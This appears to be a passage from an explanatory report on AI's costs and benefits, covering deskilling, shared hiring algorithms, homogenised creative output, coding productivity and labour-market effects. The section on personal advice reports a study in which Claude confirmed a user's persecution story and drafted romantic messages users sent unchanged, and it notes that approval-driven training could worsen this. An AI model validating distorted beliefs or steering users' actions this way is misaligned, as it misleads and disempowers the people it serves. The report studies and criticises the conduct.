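How much deskilling matters depends on how often people have to work without the tool or correct its mistakes. In this invented example, a team handles 10,000 cases a year with a tool that is 97% accurate but unavailable for 200 of the cases. Each year, the team's unaided accuracy and the share of the tool's errors it catches both fall by one percentage point.

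| | At the start | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Team's accuracy without the tool | 90% | 80% |
| Share of the tool's errors the team catches | 50% | 40% |
| Errors in the 200 cases without the tool | 20 | 40 |
| Tool's errors that get through in the other 9,800 cases | 147 | 176 |
| Total errors in the year | 167 | 216 |

After a decade, a loss of skill too small to notice from one year to the next leads the team to make 49 more errors a year, more than half of them because of weaker checking. The team still makes far fewer errors than the 1,000 a year it would make without the tool and with its skill intact. But if the tool failed for a whole year, the deskilled team would make 2,000 errors, twice as many as before it had the tool.

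The team could stay in practice by handling 500 live cases a year without the tool, but this would be expensive. At the start, the team makes errors in 10% of cases alone and 1.5% with the tool, so it would make about 42 extra errors a year. Practising on 500 old cases with known answers would harm nobody and, at five minutes a case and $1 a minute, would cost $2,500 a year. If an error costs $200 and this practice prevents the whole decline in skill, it would pay for itself from the third year.

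## When many people take the same advice

When many organisations use the same tool, they make the same mistakes about the same people. Unlike loss of skill, which can happen in a single team, this problem arises only when the tool is widely used.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 good applicants each apply to the same three employers. At first, each employer relies on its own recruiters, who wrongly reject 20% of these applicants, independently of the other two employers. Then all three buy the same screening tool, which wrongly rejects 15%, and follow its recommendations.

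| | Separate recruiters | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants each employer rejects | 200 | 150 |
| Wrongful rejections in total | 600 | 450 |
| Good applicants all three reject | 8 (0.8%) | 150 (15%) |

With separate recruiters, an applicant's chance of three wrongful rejections is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. With the tool, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but they all wrongly reject the same 150 people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) points out that average error rates hide this harm, even though a first job offer usually matters far more to an applicant than a second. Employers wouldn't notice it either, because each sees only its own decisions.

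### How a more accurate ranking can leave both firms worse off

The employers in that example gain from the tool, and only some applicants lose. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that employers can lose too. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop that a single disease could destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan find that employers can lose even without a comparable disaster.

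In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available, who always accepts. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

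One version of the model assumes that a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order:

probability of a ranking ∝ φ^(−number of pairs in the wrong order)

A higher φ means greater accuracy. Suppose three applicants are worth $100,000, $50,000 and $0 to either firm. The recruiters (φ = 2) rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm (φ = 2.17) 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under these invented figures.

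| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | $62,100 | $61,500 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with a hire worth $61,800, about $300 less than if both had kept their recruiters. This is because the firm that hires second uses the same ranking as the first. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best applicant last, both firms miss that person. This happens 12.7% of the time, whereas two separate recruiters both miss the best applicant 11.6% of the time.

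Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a trap exists whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires after another must do better if the earlier firm used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the version above, but not in every standard model of ranking. In one model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival than by using an equally accurate recruiter.

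The trap also requires the algorithm to be only slightly better than the recruiters. In the example, it must put the best applicant first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If it were more accurate, both firms would gain from sharing it. The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, of about 0.2%, although they can also construct cases in which hiring goes from worthwhile to loss-making. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

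### Do real employers fit the model?

Real employers seldom receive identical rankings, even from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games measuring traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. pymetrics trained models for particular clients, using the game results of staff already doing the job, but 42 models screened applicants for jobs at more than one company.

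Applicants still tended to get the same answer everywhere. Among those who applied for four jobs, the models recommended rejecting 10% from all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so by a rough calculation, independent decisions would have rejected about 3% from all four. Only 522 people applied for ten jobs, and the models recommended rejecting 4% of them, about 21 people, from all ten. One cause may be that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session could count against someone at several employers.

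When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 models, every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But applicants who chose jobs in the usual way would need to apply for 25 to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The model's other main assumption is that recruiters make unrelated mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues tested this using an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. But comparing this result with the results from the games probably exaggerates the algorithms' effect. The researchers made the invented applicants about equally attractive, while the people who played the games differed in ability, and any method should reject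 weak applicants more often. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they can't tell how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

People's mistakes can also overlap, particularly if they had the same training. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 photographs of skin lesions, using biopsies to determine the correct answers. The dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. But the models' shared failures were most common on the darkest skin, at 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected from independent mistakes, while the dermatologists' pattern did not differ significantly by skin tone. The comparison shows that human opinions aren't always independent, but two dermatologists and two models are too few to show that people's opinions are generally more alike than machines'.

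### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying from different suppliers helps less when their systems tend to fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues also examined commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and the tone of written reviews. On one set of spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. When a system improved, only about 10% of its gains were on items that the other two had also got wrong, although those items made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed.

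Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

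Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models rank real résumés for simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random, and 75% if they had all used the same model. Some of the applicants who got no interview were presumably unsuitable for the job.

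*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigated the source of the similarity. The study tested ten models from different companies, each in two versions, one trained only to predict text and one trained further to follow instructions. The models chose between two fictional applicants for a job. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more often than not. The further training raised the share excluded from 5.6% to 17.3%, compared with about 1% if a coin flip had decided each model's preference.

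The further training made the models give more weight to skills and experience, so they agreed more often about which of the two applicants to reject as weaker. Most of this increase is therefore not evidence of shared error. But the training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. Afterwards, the models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. The applications were short summaries, not full résumés, and no employer acted on the choices, so the size of the effect in real hiring is unknown.

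### When consistency helps applicants

When firms share a ranking, some applicants are rejected everywhere, but those at the top get several offers and can choose between them. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model does not allow that choice. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When all the firms used one model, the people they hired ended up at firms they liked better, on average, than when the firms used different models. The number of jobs stayed the same, so when one person was excluded, someone else could take the place.

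A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to find a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. The smaller gap is fairer to people whose jobs or children leave them little time to apply. Firms hired best when each used the latest model from a different company. Those models agreed more than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

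Consistency is also fair in one sense, because two identical applications get the same answer. But it makes a bias harder to escape. A 50-year-old turned down by one prejudiced recruiter can try another firm, though that helps less if the other firm's model has the same bias. Checking a supplier's overall figures may not reveal the problem. Across all pymetrics jobs, Black applicants passed at a rate close enough to other groups' to satisfy the usual American test for discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, about 11% of the jobs failed the test, and 31% of Black applicants had applied for at least one of them.

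### Stories, essays and research topics

In creative work, sameness can be a loss even if nobody makes a mistake. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them request ideas from GPT-4. When writers could see up to five ideas, readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than stories written without AI, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more alike. Each writer had a good reason to use the ideas, as each firm did to use the algorithm, but readers got less variety.

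Suggestions can also pull writers towards the habits of another culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, reports an experiment with 118 Indian and American participants. They wrote about subjects chosen to bring out their cultural practices and values, and a randomly chosen group saw AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians, presumably because the Americans had to change them less. The researchers call this evidence of "AI colonialism", which is a large claim for an experiment of this size. The experiment measured what people wrote while they saw the suggestions, so it can't show whether their later writing or their values changed.

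Scientists may face a similar conflict between personal and collective gain. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026, compares natural scientists who use AI in their research with those who don't. The AI users published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier, but their work covered about a 5% narrower range of topics. The researchers say they cannot fully establish that AI caused these differences. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt AI sooner, and it is easiest to use on topics that already have plenty of data.

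A narrower range of topics isn't necessarily bad for science if the abandoned ones were unpromising. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the net effect on creativity theoretically ambiguous, because AI may speed up the search close to existing knowledge while discouraging searches further from it.

Better prompts may restore some of the variety. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch asked GPT-4 to suggest new products for students. Its ideas were normally less varied than those from a group of people, but a prompt that made it work in several steps made them almost as varied. However, Kim and colleagues cite research in which changing the prompts and the randomness of a model's answers did not restore variety. Individual writers also have little reason to make the effort, because a less typical story mostly benefits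 people who read many stories.

### Advice on personal decisions

People also bring private problems to a shared adviser, and may stop forming their own views about them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs of this. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Deskilling alone doesn't count, since a sailor who uses satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars can still go where they want.

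About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed an elaborate story of persecution. About 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort the user's actions. In some of these, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users appeared to send them unchanged. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Although the overall rates are low, 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

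An automated system that uses Claude rated the conversations, which protected users' privacy but meant that Claude was judging the work of Claude models. Kim and colleagues found that models used to grade other models tend to overrate less accurate ones, especially those from the same company, because they share those models' mistakes. Claude might similarly overlook a distorted belief that it would have endorsed.

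The ratings also measure only potential harm, because the researchers could usually see just one conversation and not what the user did next. A few users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". The study didn't compare users with people who asked a friend or used a search engine, so it can't show whether Claude made anyone less independent than they would otherwise have been. It also didn't test whether users' opinions became more alike, although the analysts who adopted their assistant's random preferences show how that could happen.

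Among conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave conversations with these cases a thumbs-up more often than other conversations, so a company that trained its assistant to win such approval could make the problem worse.

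## What firms and the economy gain

If AI saves a worker 30% of the time on tasks that fill 20% of the working week, it frees at most 6% of the week (0.3 × 0.2), or 2.4 hours out of 40. The employer gains from those hours only if the worker uses them productively, and the survey of Korean workers suggested that people mostly spend the time they save on leisure.

Even if workers use the time they save well, output may not rise if another step limits how much gets finished. Suppose five analysts each write two reports a week, and their manager has time to approve ten. If AI lets the analysts write 15, the manager can still approve only ten, so clients get no more reports. To release more, the company has to find the manager some help or accept less thorough checks.

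### A company that doubled its code changes

A software company ran into this problem after its chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

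By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Some of that increase may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's change in output with that of colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with experience.

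The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was about 44% in code projects created since 2022, but in older ones it was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that early-2025 tools slowed experts down on large, mature projects.

Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how the company coped.

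| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By a rough calculation from these shares, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that drew a written human comment also rose by about two-thirds, so reviewers did more work in total but covered a smaller share of the code.

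The lighter review did no obvious damage. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures would miss faults that surface months later and code that is harder to maintain. As with any adviser that is usually right, less checking may have been sensible, or the company may not yet have seen the harm.

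The tools were also expensive. Spending on Claude Code, the main one, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, $856 would buy about 14 hours, or 9% of a working month. AI would then have to raise a developer's useful output by more than 9% to pay for itself, before counting the extra review. A 46% increase would easily cover the spending, but a 14% increase would leave little margin. The company also had unusually good conditions, including many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

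### From code to software people use

Much work remains between a pull request and a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains at later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task.

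| Measure of output | Level with AI, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a "weak-link" model, in which people still have to review the code and prepare each release. The model's main parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. They estimate it at 0.25, which is close to zero, the value at which extra code is useless without extra human work.

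In a simplified version with one human step and equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

where 1 is the starting level of each. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by 2.8 raises it by 24%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. A company in this position would gain more from speeding up its reviews than from buying a better code-writing tool.

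Releasing more software doesn't necessarily lead people to use more of it. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, using downloads or user ratings to measure use. The number of new apps rose in the first three, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or users may take longer to find the good ones, and the data cannot show which.

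The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because developers chose when to adopt the tools. It also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which could be valuable without appearing in an app store. But it is a reason not to treat the amount of AI-written code as a measure of its benefit. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

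### Work passed to colleagues

A worker can also save time by leaving more work for someone else. If AI saves the writer of a report 30 minutes, but two readers each need 20 extra minutes to understand it, the company loses 10 minutes.

The evidence on how often this happens comes mostly from surveys, some by companies with a commercial interest in the subject. BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, surveyed 1,150 American desk workers with the Stanford Social Media Lab in September 2025. In *Workslop is the new busywork*, 40% said that in the past month they had received "workslop", AI-made work that looks good but lacks substance. Each case took about two hours to deal with, and BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

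Those figures seem to count time that recipients would have spent anyway. In AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, a BetterUp researcher says that recipients would have spent all but about 20 minutes of the two hours even if the sender had not used AI. If the $9 million is based on the full two hours, the extra cost due to AI is closer to $1.5 million.

Workday (2026), a business software company, reports that workers lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to correcting, rewriting and checking its output. According to ERP Today's *Workday Research Finds AI Productivity Gains Are Lost to Rework*, the survey covered 3,200 employees and business leaders, and only 14% of workers had a consistent net gain. If the 6% of the week saved in the opening example doesn't already account for rework, a 40% loss would reduce it to 3.6%. But these figures rely on people's own estimates of time, and METR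 found such estimates unreliable when it checked them against measurements.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) said colleagues' use of AI moved work to them instead of removing it. Some had to verify claims the sender had not checked, or received AI answers to questions they could have asked the AI themselves. They also became more suspicious of the sender's later work, which could make them slower to accept it even when it was good.

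### What shows up in pay and profits

If AI made workers much more productive, their pay or hours might change. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark by linking a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations in which chatbots should be especially useful, such as software development, marketing and teaching. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the earnings and hours of workers who used chatbots had changed no differently from those of similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%, and even daily users showed no effect.

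*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of the study, still found that chatbots saved an average of about 3% of working time. If employers passed a third of a 3% productivity gain on to workers, pay would rise by 1%, an increase too small for the newer estimates to rule out. Employers might also keep the gain as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices. The study did not measure firms' output.

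According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. AI also created new work, and about a third of it was reviewing AI output and checking that it followed the rules. Teachers, for example, had to detect homework that students had written with AI. That work may be necessary, but it should not count as extra output because AI created the need for it. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and those who moved saw their pay grow faster. The records end in December 2024, before coding agents came into wide use.

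More recent evidence on profits comes from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a report by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people, mostly executives and managers, in May and June. Of these, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes. That 37% was about the same as a year earlier, although more organisations were using AI widely.

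The 37% is a share of respondents and does not measure how much money their organisations made. It would stay the same if earnings grew only at companies that already reported a benefit. Only 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned work, compared with a quarter of the others. Organisations may benefit from AI because they redesign work, as the Swedish mammography trial also suggests, but well-run companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and making money.

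### Acemoglu's formula

The economist Daron Acemoglu extended the calculation for one worker to a whole economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His formula is

productivity gain = share of affected tasks × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by economic value, within ten years. Early experiments suggested that it saved about 27% of labour costs, which came to about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

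The estimated gain depends almost entirely on the share of tasks AI affects and how much it cuts their cost, and Acemoglu's figures for both now look dated. He took the cost savings from experiments with tools that predate coding agents, and based the share of tasks on what seemed profitable to automate at the time. If AI affected 20% of tasks and cut their cost by 20%, the gain would be 4%, six times his estimate.

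The formula also counts only existing tasks, so it leaves out possible benefits from new products and from discoveries that AI might help scientists make. Companies may need years to train staff and reorganise work before the gains appear. Economists call this pattern the "productivity J-curve", because measured productivity can dip before it rises. Humlum and Vestergaard think their results fit the early part of such a curve. At the software company, output took ten months to double.

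Bottlenecks are a reason to expect smaller gains. The formula is accurate for small cost savings, but when a task is already very cheap and other steps still limit output, cutting its cost further adds little, as in the weak-link model.

Later forecasts are mostly higher. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with other estimates of the inputs and got productivity gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives 0.25 to 0.6 points. Over ten years, 0.6 points a year would make an economy about 6% more productive. These forecasts depend on assumptions about adoption, and nobody has yet measured a national gain of that size and shown that AI caused it.

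### Fewer jobs for young workers

Some employers may benefit from AI by hiring fewer people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, found no widespread loss of jobs in American records from the payroll company ADP. But by June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

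The 19% is a relative figure. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others, which put it about 19% lower in relative terms (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with no comparable rise in departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work.

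Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped as interest rates rose, which could have produced a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

Other checks weaken the evidence that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data cannot establish how much of the gap AI caused.

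The Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard also found a decline in early-career jobs in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced their hiring of young workers any more than other firms. This is evidence against chatbots causing the decline, which should be steeper at firms that encouraged their use if they were replacing young workers. However, employers whose staff barely use AI could still be hiring less because they expect it to improve. The Danish data also end 18 months before the American data. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes the evidence as inconclusive and considers it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups.

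Employers have also overestimated job cuts from AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the next year. In the survey a year later, 14% said it had, and 39% expected cuts over the following year.

If AI causes part of the hiring gap, an employer that hires fewer beginners saves on wages now but may later lack experienced staff who can catch an AI's mistakes. If every employer relies on hiring experienced people from its competitors, there will eventually be too few of them.

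### A net-benefit account

The value of an AI assistant to everyone it affects is

net benefit = time saved + errors avoided − checking − errors and work passed on − lost skill − costs to outsiders − price of the tool

Here "time saved" means the time saved before subtracting time spent checking. If a study has already subtracted checking time, including it again would count it twice. The table shows how much researchers know about each term except the price, which an employer can find on its bills.

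| Term | Measured so far | Largely unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Minutes per task, in randomised trials | The value of what people do with the time |
| Errors avoided | Accuracy in experiments, and outcomes in a few field trials | The money saved in most occupations |
| Checking | Reviewing time in one small trial, and review load at one company | The cost in ordinary office work |
| Errors and work passed on | Recipients' estimates, and the share of code changes undone | Faults that surface months later |
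| Lost skill | Unaided work after some months of AI use, in a few professions | Losses over years |
| Costs to outsiders | Rejection of the same applicants by many employers, and the gap in young people's employment | How much harm AI caused, and its cost |

An invented example shows how much the unmeasured terms matter. A worker who costs $60 an hour saves 2.4 hours a week with AI.

| Item | Value per week |
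|---|---|
| Time saved (2.4 hours) | +$144 |
| Errors avoided | +$20 |
| Checking (50 minutes) | −$50 |
| Colleagues' extra work (30 minutes) | −$30 |
| Price of the tool | −$20 |
| Total before lost skill and costs to outsiders | +$64 |

The employer gains if lost skill costs it less than $64 a week, but society as a whole gains only if lost skill and the costs to outsiders total less than $64. The employer has little reason to count the costs to outsiders because it doesn't pay them. If the worker takes half of the saved time as leisure, the worker is better off, but the employer loses $72 of the benefit and is $8 worse off overall.

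Employers could measure more of these terms by giving a tool to randomly chosen teams instead of individuals. When only some members of a team have the tool, the colleagues who receive their faulty drafts may be in the comparison group. The extra work of handling those drafts would then slow the comparison group and make the tool look better than it is. Comparing teams on finished work would count most of that extra work, along with any delays in review.
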